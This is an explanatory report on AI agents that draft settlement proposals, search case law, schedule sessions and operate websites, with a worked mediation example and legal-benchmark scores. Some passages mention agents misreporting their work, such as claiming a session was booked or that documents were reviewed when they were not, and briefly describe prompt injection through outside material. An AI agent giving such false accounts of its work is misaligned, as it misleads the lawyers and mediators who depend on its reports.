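# AI agents that prepare settlement documents: drafting, legal search, scheduling and computer use

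## Settlement talks and the software agents that prepare for them

A settlement is a contract in which the parties to a legal dispute agree to end it without waiting for a judge's decision. Civil disputes (those over debts, injuries, jobs or contracts, rather than crimes) can settle at almost any point, sometimes through a single exchange of letters and sometimes after weeks of talks with a mediator, a neutral person who helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a result. Much of the work happens between meetings, when someone has to turn notes into terms, check the law, find missing papers and set the next date. AI agents, language models that work through a task step by step using software tools, can now attempt all of this work.

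### How a civil dispute settles

Talks usually start with a demand and an offer, which can be very far apart. *Essentials of Mediation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) describes a car accident victim with $6,000 of out-of-pocket losses whose inexperienced lawyer demanded $1.2 million. The insurer's claims adjuster refused to respond to such a high demand, and the talks broke down. A mediator then met privately with the victim and the lawyer, learned that they would take much less, and asked them for a far lower figure. She offered to tell the adjuster that they had lowered their demand only because she had asked both sides to move, and that they expected a similar move in return. Three hours later the case settled for $27,500.

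That private meeting was a caucus. A typical mediation session opens with everybody in one room, where the lawyers or the parties put their case. The mediator then meets each side separately in caucuses and passes on only what that side permits. In Oxford University Press' *Figure 12.4 The Mediation Process*, a checklist from a law textbook, the mediator writes down a counter-offer in full, including the figures and reasoning, and gets the offering party's authority before disclosing it to the other side. The work after the session draws on notes like these.

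Something other than money may be blocking a settlement. In another case from Folberg and colleagues, a company that processed chemical waste had fought a neighbour for years over its licences. The mediator noticed that the neighbour grew angriest about waste trucks parked across from his house. The company wanted the trucks gone too, but could not widen its driveway without a narrow strip of the neighbour's unused land. The neighbour transferred the strip, and the company widened the driveway.

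When both sides have stopped moving, the mediator may propose terms that the parties can only accept or reject. *The Whys and Hows of a Mediator's Proposal* (Jossen, 2024) gives the example of a proposed $5 million payment when one party demands $15 million and the other will pay $300,000. Each side answers the mediator privately. If either refuses, both learn only that there is no deal, so nobody loses bargaining position by saying yes. The figure estimates where the case might settle now, not what the claim is worth, according to the SDNY Mediator Advisory Committee's *SDNY Mediator Tip Sheet* (2022), written for mediators at the federal trial court in Manhattan. The committee treats the proposal as almost always the mediator's last act in a case, but in practice a mediator may make several. *How I Learned to Love Mediator's Proposals* (Gupta, 2025) describes a dispute between business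 partners that took 35 hours of talks and three rounds of proposals, with terms covering nearly 20 points over four single-spaced pages.

Parties who reach agreement often first sign a short memorandum or term sheet with the main points, and the lawyers then write the full settlement agreement. Whether the term sheet is binding depends on its wording and local law. A settlement proposal, by contrast, is a draft for discussion and binds no one. A written settlement becomes a contract between the parties once they sign it, as the American Arbitration Association's *The Mediation Process* explains.

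### The work between sessions

If a session ends without a deal, the mediator often follows up by telephone or e-mail or calls another session. Henning Mediation's *The Mediator's Proposal* recommends waiting a day or two before sending a proposal, so that tempers cool and the parties can reach decision makers who were absent. Timken's *A Guide to AI-Enhanced Mediation*, a largely promotional text, suggests contacting the lawyers after three to five days and gauging their interest in a compromise after ten to fourteen.

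Suppose the session about the waste trucks had ended with both sides receptive to the idea of the land strip but nothing in writing. Someone would first have to record what the parties agreed and what they left open, such as the width of the strip and who pays the surveyor. A promise like "The company will widen the driveway" would need a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Someone would also have to check the legal requirements, since a promise to transfer land generally has to be in writing, the neighbour's mortgage lender may have to consent, and the driveway may need a permit. Other tasks would include finding the deed and, if the company pays in instalments, working out the amounts and the interest. The next session would need a date that suits everyone who must attend. At the Orange County Superior Court in California, that means all parties and decision makers, plus a representative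 with authority from any insurer involved.

These jobs depend on each other. If a survey shows a narrower strip of land than the neighbour remembered, the terms change, and the price and the list of people who need to attend may change too.

### Models, tools and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can draft a clause about the strip of land from the mediator's notes, but it then stops and keeps no memory of the exchange. It needs tools to do more. Tools are functions it can call to search case law, edit a document or create a calendar event. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software around it runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

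That surrounding software is called the harness. It supplies the instructions and files, and it sets limits, such as blocking every outgoing e-mail until the lawyer has approved it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records this broad use of the word, which covers everything in an agent except the model. Some engineers use it only for the part that runs the model and executes its requests.

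An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside such a harness. In the driveway case, the model might first request a search of the case file for the deed. The search finds only a tax bill with a parcel number, so the model requests the county's land records for that number. The records include the deed, which refers to a mortgage, so the model drafts a clause that makes the transfer conditional on the lender's consent and adds the lender's letter to the list of missing documents. Each action depended on the previous result rather than on a sequence written beforehand. The loop ends when the model returns a finished draft or the harness reaches its step limit.

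Agents reach outside services mainly through connectors and computer use. A connector is a standard link to a service. O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, describes one that lets Anthropic's Claude models and other assistants search CourtListener, a free database with millions of American court decisions, and check the citations in a draft. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, was then still building a tool to show whether a case remains good law. A county land registry may offer no connector. The agent can then fall back on computer use, in which it receives screenshots and operates the website with clicks and keystrokes.

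Much legal software that uses a language model is not an agent in this sense. *Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the programmer fixes the order of steps in advance. A settlement workflow might always summarise the notes, fill in the firm's template and send the result to the lawyer, even when the notes mention a deed that nobody has. Some products are simpler still and do a single drafting job. For example, the tool in the American Arbitration Association's *Why the AI Agreement to Mediate Builder Matters* (2026) drafts the agreement to enter mediation from details that the user supplies.

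Anthropic recommends using the simplest design that does the job and reserving agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the steps. Agents are more flexible, but they cost more and their errors compound. An agent that misreads an instalment date in the notes may put the wrong date in the calendar, calculate interest from it, and write a default clause around it. The mistake is then harder to see because the calendar, the interest calculation and the clause are all consistent.

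### Three people an agent might work for

An agent's principal is the person it works for. In settlement talks, the principal can be a party's lawyer, a party without a lawyer, or the mediator. A request that is proper from one of them may be improper from another.

A party's lawyer knows the client's private facts, including the lowest sum the client would accept, but knows about the other side only what it has revealed or the lawyer has found out. The lawyer may advise the client and argue and bargain on the client's behalf, while the client makes the decision. *Understanding and Presenting a Mediator's Proposal*, from JAMS, a large private provider of mediators, describes the lawyer's job as interpreting the proposal for the client, not merely passing it on. The lawyer's agent can therefore draft in the client's favour from the whole client file, but that file includes the client's bottom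 line, which must not appear in the version sent to the opponent.

Parties without a lawyer are just as free to favour themselves, but they have no professional to spot a clause that gives too much away or a case that does not exist. Folberg and colleagues list the lack of a lawyer as one reason a person may be unable to negotiate effectively in mediation. An agent might partly make up for that lack, but it might also become the party's only source of legal information, with nobody to check it. O'Diah suggests that people who represent themselves can use the CourtListener connector to understand filings and find similar cases, but concedes that it is most immediately useful to people who already know how to work with legal data.

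A mediator may hold both sides' secrets but may not use them to either side's advantage. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, forbid her to convey anything from a private session, "directly or indirectly", without the consent of the person who disclosed it. The standards have no force of law unless a court or regulator adopts them. The American Arbitration Association also says that a mediator may not give legal advice during the session, even if she is a lawyer. A question such as "is this clause enforceable?" is routine for a lawyer's agent, but a mediator who forwarded her agent's answer to the parties could be giving prohibited legal advice.

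A mediator's agent can breach confidentiality without quoting anyone. If one side admits in caucus that it would take $40,000, and the agent, which has both sides' caucus notes, drafts a proposal at exactly that figure, the other side may be able to work out what happened. Keeping the notes from the agent altogether has a drawback, since a mediator's proposal legitimately draws on what she has learned in private. She has to make sure that a reader cannot infer the confidence from the text.

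### From dispute platforms to agents

People used software to settle disputes long before language models. SquareTrade began handling disputes between eBay buyers and sellers in 1999, and the Dutch platform Rechtwijzer, later known for divorce cases, followed in 2007. Researchers came to call such technology a "fourth party", alongside the disputants and the mediator. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes how Rechtwijzer gathered each side's stance and priorities to find points of agreement, and how +Acordo in Brazil applied predefined parameters to the details of a claim to propose a settlement. On PARLe-OPC, a platform that a Montreal laboratory ran with Quebec's consumer protection authority, 70% of cases settled, 45% in direct negotiation and 25% with a mediator. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and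 Benyekhlef, 2023) reports these figures without a comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the cases would have settled anyway.

Westermann and colleagues built LLMediator, an experimental chat platform, on OpenAI's GPT-4. It checked each party's message for inflammatory words and offered a calmer version, which the sender could use, edit or ignore. In one example, a tenant complained that the landlord had done nothing about a leak for weeks and threatened to go to court. The calmer version reminded the landlord that the tenant had raised the leak and expressed hope of solving it "before considering legal action", but it left out the complaint of inaction, which might matter legally. On request, the system also drafted an intervention for the mediator from the last ten messages. In a dispute over a camera broken in the post, the mediator told it only to find out the camera's model,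 value and condition. The draft added that the packaging was partly responsible, which the researchers acknowledged could look like taking sides. A third function sent such messages straight to the parties without human review, and the researchers thought it would need considerable study before deployment. They tried the system only on fictitious disputes and ran no study with users.

Even in that last mode, LLMediator could only post messages in a chat. The survey *LLM Agents in Law*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), traces the shift since then towards legal systems that plan, keep a memory of the matter and query outside databases. This shift is partly intended to reduce hallucinations, which are statements or citations that a model made up or that its source does not support. Commercial products have moved the same way. LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations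 with Claude* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters was testing a version of its CoCounsel assistant designed to choose its own tools and change course mid-task.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Scored tests give an agent set tasks and grade the results, often against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written by experts. They measure the model and its harness together, and one good run is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The grader also has to check the result itself, such as the calendar entry, because an agent can report that it has booked a session when it hasn't. Experiments with people can show whether AI help changes what parties agree to, or whether lawyers catch the mistakes in a draft, although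 volunteers in an invented dispute have little to lose. In security tests, researchers plant text in a document, web page or invitation that the agent may take for an instruction (a prompt injection). These tests show what an attacker could achieve but provide little evidence of how often anyone tries. Court and incident records document real harm but don't count the cases in which the same software worked. Legal rules establish who answers for a document and who must approve it, whatever the quality of the draft. Little of this evidence covers drafting, legal search, scheduling and computer use in combination, so any judgment about an agent that does all of this work between two sessions has to rely largely on tests of the separate tasks.

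## How an agent gets from one session to the next proposal

Most public accounts of how legal agents work come from the companies that sell them or from researchers describing their own systems. These accounts describe which files an agent reads, which tools it can call and where it waits for a person, but not how well it performs. A step that looks sensible in a product document may still fail often in use. This section uses an invented dispute to make the steps easier to follow.

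### A $120,000 claim

A builder is suing a restaurant owner for $120,000 over a renovation, and the owner says the work was defective. After one session with a mediator, the builder's last demand is $90,000 and the owner's last offer is $55,000. Suppose the builder has a 60% chance of winning the full amount and otherwise gets nothing. Each side would have to spend another $25,000 on lawyers and experts to reach a judgment, and could not recover that money from the other.

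On average, a trial would leave the builder with 0.6 × 120,000 − 25,000 = $47,000 and cost the owner 0.6 × 120,000 + 25,000 = $97,000. Any settlement between those figures is better for both of them than that average result. The $50,000 difference equals the legal costs they would save by settling now. Both last offers lie inside the range, so the parties are bargaining over how to divide the saving.

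This calculation leaves out the strain and risk of a trial, and it assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If the builder's lawyer puts the builder's chance of winning at 75% and the owner's lawyer puts it at 45%, the builder needs at least $65,000 and the owner will pay at most $79,000, so the range shrinks to $14,000. It disappears once the estimates differ by more than about 42 percentage points, because 42% of $120,000 is roughly what the two sides together would spend on the trial.

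An agent can calculate only its own principal's limit. The builder's agent has the builder's costs and an estimate of the odds from the builder's lawyer, so it can calculate the builder's minimum of $47,000. It has no access to what the owner's lawyer expects to spend or thinks of the case, so it can only guess at the owner's limit. The owner's agent can calculate that limit, $97,000, but has to guess at the builder's minimum. Both agents have the claim and the two offers, which the parties exchanged openly.

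A mediator's agent may have both sides' costs and estimates if the parties disclosed them in caucus. It can then calculate the whole range between their limits, and the mediator may use this range to judge whether a proposal has a chance of being accepted. But the proposal must not make either side's limit recognisable.

The draft in this example proposes $72,000. The midpoint between the last offers is $72,500, and $72,000 divides into 12 payments of $6,000, so the mediator can explain the sum using what everyone already knows. It is also 60% of the $120,000 claim. Suppose the builder's lawyer had given the 60% estimate in caucus, and the agent's cover note justified the sum as the average result of a trial. The owner could divide the sum by the claim and recover the builder's confidential estimate. The cover note should therefore refer only to the offers.

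### From the notes to a draft

When the mediator asks her agent for a proposal, the agent first reads the session notes, the offers, the building contract, the invoices and an expert's report on the defects. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, describe a legal agent that must make an inventory of its sources before it drafts, with separate tools for inspecting spreadsheets, Word files and e-mails. They added the inventory because agents without one sometimes claimed to have covered documents they had never opened. Among the errors they could classify in their test matters, missing facts and wrong numbers or dates were the two most common kinds. If the builder's invoices show a $9,000 deposit that the owner has already paid, an agent that skips them may leave the deposit out of its proposal.

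The agent then lists the agreed terms and the open ones, with the note that supports each entry. In this case the parties have agreed to instalments and confidentiality. They have not agreed on the total, the date of the release (the clause in which the builder gives up the claim) or the consequences of a missed payment. A language model can write a plausible clause for any of these, so an open term that nobody has labelled can appear in the draft as if the parties had agreed to it.

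One commercial product requires similar preparation from its users. Anthropic's *litigation-legal* documents a plugin for litigators, which is an installable package of instructions, connectors and helper agents for one area of practice. Under its *Demand Intake* instructions, the agent asks about leverage, the alternatives to a settlement, how bad an outcome the client could tolerate and which material is privileged (legally protected from disclosure). Under the companion *Demand Draft* instructions, it does not start a letter if the file with those answers is missing. Both sets of instructions are for a party sending a demand. A mediator would need different questions because she represents neither side and has no leverage of her own to record.

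The agent next researches the law on a clause the mediator is considering, which would make the whole original claim due if the owner misses a payment. After four payments the owner would have paid $24,000 and would owe $48,000 more under the settlement. Missing the fifth payment would raise that debt to $96,000. Courts in many American states refuse to enforce a clause that punishes one party rather than compensating the other, so the agent searches the state's decisions for similar instalment settlements and checks that the cases exist and support the point they are cited for. The mediator may choose a milder clause, such as one that makes the remaining $48,000 due at once with interest.

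The agent should do its arithmetic in code or a spreadsheet, so that the result does not depend on a model predicting the right digits. Geng and Liu use fixed programs for sums, deadlines and comparisons of numbers across documents. Here, the 12 monthly payments of $6,000 add up to $72,000, but money paid later is worth less. At an interest rate of 8% a year, the payments are worth about $69,400 on the day of the first one. The builder's lawyer will want that figure when comparing the proposal with a lump sum.

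With these results the agent writes the clauses:

- **Payment:** $72,000 in 12 monthly instalments of $6,000.
- **Default:** If the owner is more than ten days late, the whole remaining balance falls due with interest.
- **Release:** The builder gives up the claim when the last payment arrives. Until then, the agreement suspends the time limit for suing.
- **Confidentiality:** Neither side discloses the terms, except to accountants, tax authorities and lenders, or to a court if one side has to enforce them.

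The ten days, the interest and the exceptions are the agent's own suggestions, so it has to mark them as open. Anthropic's litigation plugin has separate markers for missing legal citations, unconfirmed facts and judgments that a qualified lawyer has to make. According to the plugin's documentation, a draft with unresolved markers is unfinished, however polished it reads.

Finally, the agent checks the draft against the record. Liu and colleagues call the general technique reflection, in which the agent looks for contradictions and gaps in the evidence after drafting. Geng and Liu's system checks citations, sources, numbers, dates and required sections, and puts the results in one report for the reviewer. Some designs use a separate component for critique. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes software that prepares people for mediation, using modules for prediction,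 dialogue, critique and summary. This software is a workflow rather than an agent because its modules run in a fixed order.

A mediator could also try the draft on simulated parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) includes a prompt for this. A simulated disputant receives the background, the dialogue and the final proposal, then accepts, rejects or remains undecided, with a short reason. The response might reveal a clause that reads badly to one side, but a real restaurant owner may have reasons that the model can't reproduce because they appear nowhere in the file.

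### How one misread note spreads

In the joint session the owner asked to pay monthly, starting in the next quarter. The mediator typed "12 instalments, start next qtr". The payments should run from 1 April 2027 to 1 March 2028. If the agent takes "qtr" to mean that the owner will pay every quarter, the last payment falls on 1 January 2030.

Checking the total would not reveal the error, because 12 payments of $6,000 still make $72,000. But the release arrives 22 months late, and the time limit stays suspended for that much longer. By 1 January 2028 the builder would have received $24,000 instead of $60,000. The value of the payments on the day of the first one drops from about $69,400 to $64,700. If the agent also sets payment reminders, it enters them for the wrong dates.

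An internal consistency check would miss the error in this draft. A check against the notes might miss it too, if the same model misreads the abbreviation the same way again. If the agent printed each note beside the term it became, the mediator, who remembers the conversation, would see "start next qtr" next to "quarterly" and could spot the mistake. She could spot it even earlier if the agent paused after listing the agreed and open terms, before it drafted any clauses that depend on the error.

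Once she has corrected the schedule, someone has to check that every clause that depends on it has changed too. A connector from the drafting company Definely does part of this job for Claude users by checking cross-references and showing how an edit affects the rest of an agreement. It could find a clause that still points to the old schedule, but it could not determine which schedule the owner had asked for.

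### Fixing the date and handing over

Suppose the mediator sends the proposal on Monday, 1 February 2027, and gives the parties ten business days to answer. The deadline is Tuesday, 16 February, because weekends and the federal holiday on 15 February don't count. Counting calendar days would give 11 February, and skipping only weekends would give 15 February. Geng and Liu's system stores holiday calendars for different courts and a catalogue of 66 sets of deadline rules, which record whether each period runs in calendar or business days.

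The agent can now look for a second session after that date. It can see the mediator's calendar and perhaps her colleagues', but usually not the opposing lawyers', so it drafts a message suggesting a few possible times. It has to take the list of people who must attend from the case file, because a time that suits the lawyers won't work if the owner's business partner has to approve the payments and is abroad that week.

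The agent finishes by handing over the draft, the sources for each term, the unresolved markers, the possible dates and the unsent messages. Anthropic's litigation plugin requires explicit confirmation before a document is filed, sent or executed. If the user has not connected Gmail, the plugin saves its status e-mails to lawyers as files to be sent manually. Under the instructions reposted in skills.sh's *Demand Draft*, the model revises a letter in the chat until the user approves it, then saves it as a numbered version and writes a checklist for after it is sent. Legal rules, as well as the software, determine whose approval each of these steps needs.

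Some products leave review until the end. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, a deployment guide for law firms, describes Claude Cowork, a desktop program that can work for minutes or hours across files and connected services before the lawyer reviews the result. This suits a batch of similar contracts, but in the builder's case the misread instalments would reach the clauses, the calculations and the calendar before anyone checked them.

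### What each tool can change

The four tools differ in what they can do to the world outside the conversation.

| Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Side effects | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Notes, list of terms, templates, earlier drafts | A new document or tracked changes | Creates or overwrites files; in a shared document, others may see the edit at once | Omits a fact, or writes an open term as if the parties had agreed to it |
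| Legal search | A question, a jurisdiction, citations to check | Cases, passages, court filings | Usually none, but it may set or cancel alerts, and the query may reveal client facts to the provider | Finds a real case that does not support the point or is no longer good law |
| Calendar | Attendees, length of the session, deadlines, free times | Possible dates or a booked event | Sends invitations, which may reveal who is negotiating and why | Picks the wrong day or time zone, or leaves out someone who has to agree |
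| Computer use | Screenshots, a logged-in account, a goal | A changed web page or a downloaded file | Anything the account allows, including filings and payments | Clicks the wrong control, or reports a submission that did not go through |

The harness can allow some of these actions and block others. In the builder's case, the agent could save any number of private drafts, because the mediator can delete them. But an invitation titled "Settlement at $72,000" would reach both sides immediately, and they would still know the figure after the event was cancelled. The harness could let the agent read calendars and hold a time privately, but require approval before it adds anyone else to the event.

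Computer use is harder to limit in this way. A calendar connector can offer one function for reading and another for sending invitations, and the harness can switch the second one off. But on a court's website, the agent uses the same mouse and keyboard to download a document and to file one. A read-only account would help where the court provides one. Every tool that reads outside material also exposes the agent to prompt injection.

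### Memory between sessions

Suppose the owner rejects the proposal and the parties meet again on 23 February. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so the harness has to supply the record again. The simplest way to do this is to keep a folder of files that the agent reads at the start of each run.

For each case, Anthropic's litigation plugin keeps a file with the basic facts and the legal theory, and a dated history that it only adds to. To correct an entry, the user adds a new one and leaves the old one in place. A central log lists all the cases. Ordinary Claude chats start afresh each time, but Anthropic's Projects feature keeps precedents and earlier drafts available across conversations.

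A history that keeps its mistakes is good evidence of what happened, but the agent has to read far enough to find the corrections. The builder's history might contain "quarterly payments" on 1 February and "correction: monthly" two days later. If the harness supplies a summary written between the two entries, the agent gets the wrong term again. Geng and Liu gave their agent stored summaries of the documents and found that these did not help. The original notes and the latest signed-off draft are a safer record of the settlement's terms than the agent's own summary.

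The plugin also keeps a practice profile, which applies to every case and which all its functions read first. The profile covers how much risk the organisation will accept and its settlement authority, the amount its staff may agree to pay. Suppose the restaurant belongs to a chain whose in-house lawyer may settle claims of up to $80,000 without asking the board. That figure could be part of the model's input while it writes a letter to the builder. The drafting instructions on skills.sh include a privilege filter and a scan for waiver, the accidental loss of a legal protection. Anthropic also offers a function in Word that removes internal comments before a draft goes to the other side. These checks can fail, and an outgoing letter rarely needs the $80,000 limit, so a more cautious harness would leave it out of the input.

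### Keeping caucus material apart

The same reasoning applies with more force to a mediator, who owes confidentiality to both sides. Her agent could keep the joint record in one folder and each side's caucus notes in a separate folder. If the harness gives the drafting agent only the joint folder, the model can't repeat what is in the caucus notes. Merely instructing the model to keep the notes confidential would leave both sides' secrets in the text it drafts from.

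But the mediator may want to check her proposed $72,000 against the parties' private limits. Anthropic's deployment guide describes subagents, which could help. A subagent is a helper with its own instructions, tools and context window (the text a model can take in at one time). It does one bounded job and reports the result to the main agent. Anthropic recommends subagents for keeping long cases manageable and for restricting access to sensitive systems. A mediator could adapt this by having one subagent read both caucus folders and report only whether a proposed sum lies between the two limits.

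For $72,000 the answer is yes, and the drafting agent doesn't see the limits of $47,000 and $97,000. It could still find them by asking more questions. Each yes or no can halve the range in which a limit may lie, so six answers can narrow a range of $64,000 to $1,000. The harness should therefore allow very few questions, or send the answer only to the mediator. It also has to fix the form of the answer, because a subagent that adds "yes, since the builder would take $47,000" reveals the builder's limit. If the harness then saves that sentence in the joint folder, every later run will read it.

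None of Anthropic's 12 legal plugins is designed for mediators, so a mediator would have to set up the folders and permissions herself or pay someone to do it. A party's lawyer has an easier task, because all the secrets in the file belong to one client. The lawyer can let the agent use the whole file for internal advice, then draft the version for the opponent in a separate run that has no access to the client's settlement limit.

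### Products on sale

Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, which announced the release of the plugins and more than 20 connectors in May 2026, describes drafting in the most detail. Claude works inside Microsoft Word, compares clauses with a firm's own standards and shows its edits as tracked changes, which a lawyer can accept or reject one by one. The litigation plugin handles demand letters, timelines of events, subpoenas and court briefs. Its listed commands include none for a mediation or settlement proposal, and the closest document it handles is the demand letter.

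The plugin relies on outside databases for legal search. When it retrieves a citation through a research connector, it tags the citation with its source. It marks citations from the model's own knowledge or the open web for checking, so without a research connector, every citation is marked. According to the deployment guide, firms should expect problems such as invented citations during a trial period.

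The calendar functions are more limited. Claude can schedule follow-ups in Outlook, and the litigation plugin has an agent that checks court records weekly and calculates possible deadlines. The plugin does not include automatic scheduling for its other recurring commands, so the user has to set reminders. A public copy of Anthropic's README file lists the Aurora connector as a tool for managing cases and calendars, but the litigation plugin's documentation describes it as read-only access to documents collected as evidence. A firm that wants to use Aurora as a calendar should test it first. Neither the announcement nor the guide describes computer use for legal work.

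People without a lawyer can use some of the same connectors. One links Claude to Courtroom5, which offers them case intake, deadline calculation and guidance on next steps. The litigation plugin, by contrast, is designed on the assumption that a lawyer will review every draft.

The CourtListener connector handles legal search, one of the four jobs. Anthropic's directory page *CourtListener* lists 14 functions. Ten search the database, retrieve records or extract and check citations. The other four create or delete search alerts and start or stop notifications about a case. These four have side effects. For example, an agent that tidies up the builder's alerts and cancels the wrong one could leave the lawyer unaware of a new filing. The page warns that Anthropic does not control which functions outside developers provide and cannot verify that those functions will work as intended.

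Some parts of the database have no function of their own because, as O'Diah explains in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect*, separate functions for everything would take up too much of the model's context. Free Law Project instead built two general functions that let the model look up which filters a part of the database accepts and then send its own query. This gives an agent wide access, but a badly chosen filter may leave out the case that matters, and the lawyer may see only a list of results with no sign that anything is missing.

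Even with a good connector, an agent may draw its answer from other sources. When a journalist at LawSites asked Claude about the copyright case between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence, Claude's overview drew on both CourtListener and other websites. When the journalist asked for the five latest entries in the court record, Claude took them directly from CourtListener. For the builder's default clause, the mediator would therefore have to check the source of each statement as well as whether she had switched the connector on. CourtListener's connector launched without a way to check whether a case is still good law, but Anthropic lists a connector to the research service Descrybe that can show how later courts have treated a case.

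Practice-management software adds a connection to a firm's files and deadlines. Since August 2026 Clio has offered court monitoring inside Clio Work, its program for legal research and drafting. When a court issues an order or changes a date, the program attaches an alert to the client's case, and the lawyer can retrieve the filing, research the issue and draft a response. The documents and deadlines carry over to Clio Manage, where the firm keeps its tasks, messages and bills. This would help if the court moved the builder's trial date between sessions. Clio does not describe a way to find a time that suits both parties and their lawyers, and the coverage of its court monitoring varies by court.

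Amazon entered the market on 30 November 2026 with legal agents for AWS Quick, its workplace AI program. *Amazon Web Services rolls out AI agents for lawyers* (Li, 2026) reports that the agents take information from a firm's existing systems and prepare drafts and analyses for a lawyer to review. Lawyers still decide whether to accept contract terms, and the program offers audit trails and permission controls. An AWS product page describes searching case law and statutes and drafting from a firm's own templates, but it does not mention calendar functions or computer use.

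The agents can also work in a new shared document program. *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026) describes agents that leave comments, make tracked edits, suggest a change when a new e-mail affects the draft and update figures from connected databases. If a figure in a settlement proposal changes after the client has approved it, the change could amount to a new offer, so a lawyer would have to disconnect the figures from the databases before sending the document.

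Amazon's legal agents are also very new. *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools* (Millward, 2026) reported in early December that the collection of industry tools that includes them was still in preview. Amazon says the agents can help people decide which documents are privileged, but *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026) found no accuracy, error or time-saving figures for that work in Amazon's announcement.

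Other large companies sell comparable packages. Microsoft's Copilot for Legal has more than 20 legal functions, including drafting and obligation tracking (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). OpenAI released Astra for Law in September with 26 plugins from legal software companies (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*).

| Product | Drafting | Legal search | Calendar | Computer use |
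|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's legal plugins and connectors | Yes | Yes, through connectors | Partly: follow-ups and court deadlines | Not documented |
| CourtListener connector | No | Yes | No, only alerts about cases and searches | No |
| Clio Work with Clio Manage | Yes | Yes | Partly: court deadlines and tasks | Not documented |
| Amazon's legal agents | Yes | Yes | Not documented | Not documented |

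A mediator in the builder's case could therefore buy ready-made tools for most of the drafting and legal search. If the county court's records are available only on its website, she would have to add a general computer-use agent or download the documents herself. She would also have to arrange the next session with the parties herself, unless she connected a separate calendar tool and told the agent who has to attend.

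## Tests of drafting from a case file

The largest public test of how well agents draft from a case file is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Each task gives an agent a folder of documents and a short request, and a judge grades the draft against a long rubric. In November 2026 the best agent met 96% of the criteria but produced a complete draft in 27% of tasks.

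### How Harvey's benchmark works

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. The instructions average fifty words and read like a partner's request to a junior lawyer, stating what the partner needs but not how to produce it. The agent works from a closed file that contains both the documents it needs and irrelevant ones.

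One task concerns an invented $458 million takeover of a software company. The agent has to find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect and write a memo for the deal team. The file contains eight important contracts, nine planted legal issues, and other papers, such as an annual report, that may not matter. The rubric divides each issue into four to nine criteria, 57 in all. The agent meets one criterion if its memo points out that a licence stops being exclusive after the takeover, and another if the memo adds up the financial exposure.

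The collection has about 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet. A draft passes only if it meets every criterion, a rule Harvey calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a deal is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or emerge after closing. The same reasoning applies to a settlement agreement that is correct except for its release, since a faulty release might let the claimant sue again.

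Harvey has a commercial interest in how people measure legal AI. LawSites pointed out that Harvey's team and its research partners chose what counts as good legal work, although this does not make the benchmark unreliable. This matters for settlement talks because Harvey modelled the tasks on the work of associates at large firms, whereas a tenant negotiating with a landlord has fewer documents and no law firm partner to write the instruction.

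### Scores from May to November 2026

The first results were low. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with an all-pass rate of 7.1%, and GPT-5.5 reached 2.1%, according to Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026). Each task took Opus about 22 minutes and cost about $51. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported 14.2% for Claude Fable 5, while 13 of the 28 models tested passed no tasks.

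Two outside testers now publish regular results on 120 private tasks that Harvey supplies. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1% of tasks passed and 96.3% of criteria met. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% of tasks and 94.4% of criteria. Scores have risen since May because models have improved, but the tests have changed too. For example, Harvey has removed 17 of the private set's criteria, which no agent could have satisfied.

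No published result compares the two leaders directly. Astra for Law does not appear in Vals AI's table, and Gemini 4 Argon is not among the 15 best results that Artificial Analysis lists. Several other models appear in both lists, but in a very different order.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
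| Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Much of the difference probably comes from hallucinations. Artificial Analysis checks every draft against the source documents and gives no credit for a task if the draft contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Vals AI has no separate check of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinates and scores about the same in both versions, while Wonder loses more than half its score. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests finding the law, similarly fails any answer that cites an invalid link.

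A rubric mostly checks for what a draft should contain, so an agent can satisfy it and still add something false, such as a settlement term that nobody agreed to. In Artificial Analysis's version, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks.

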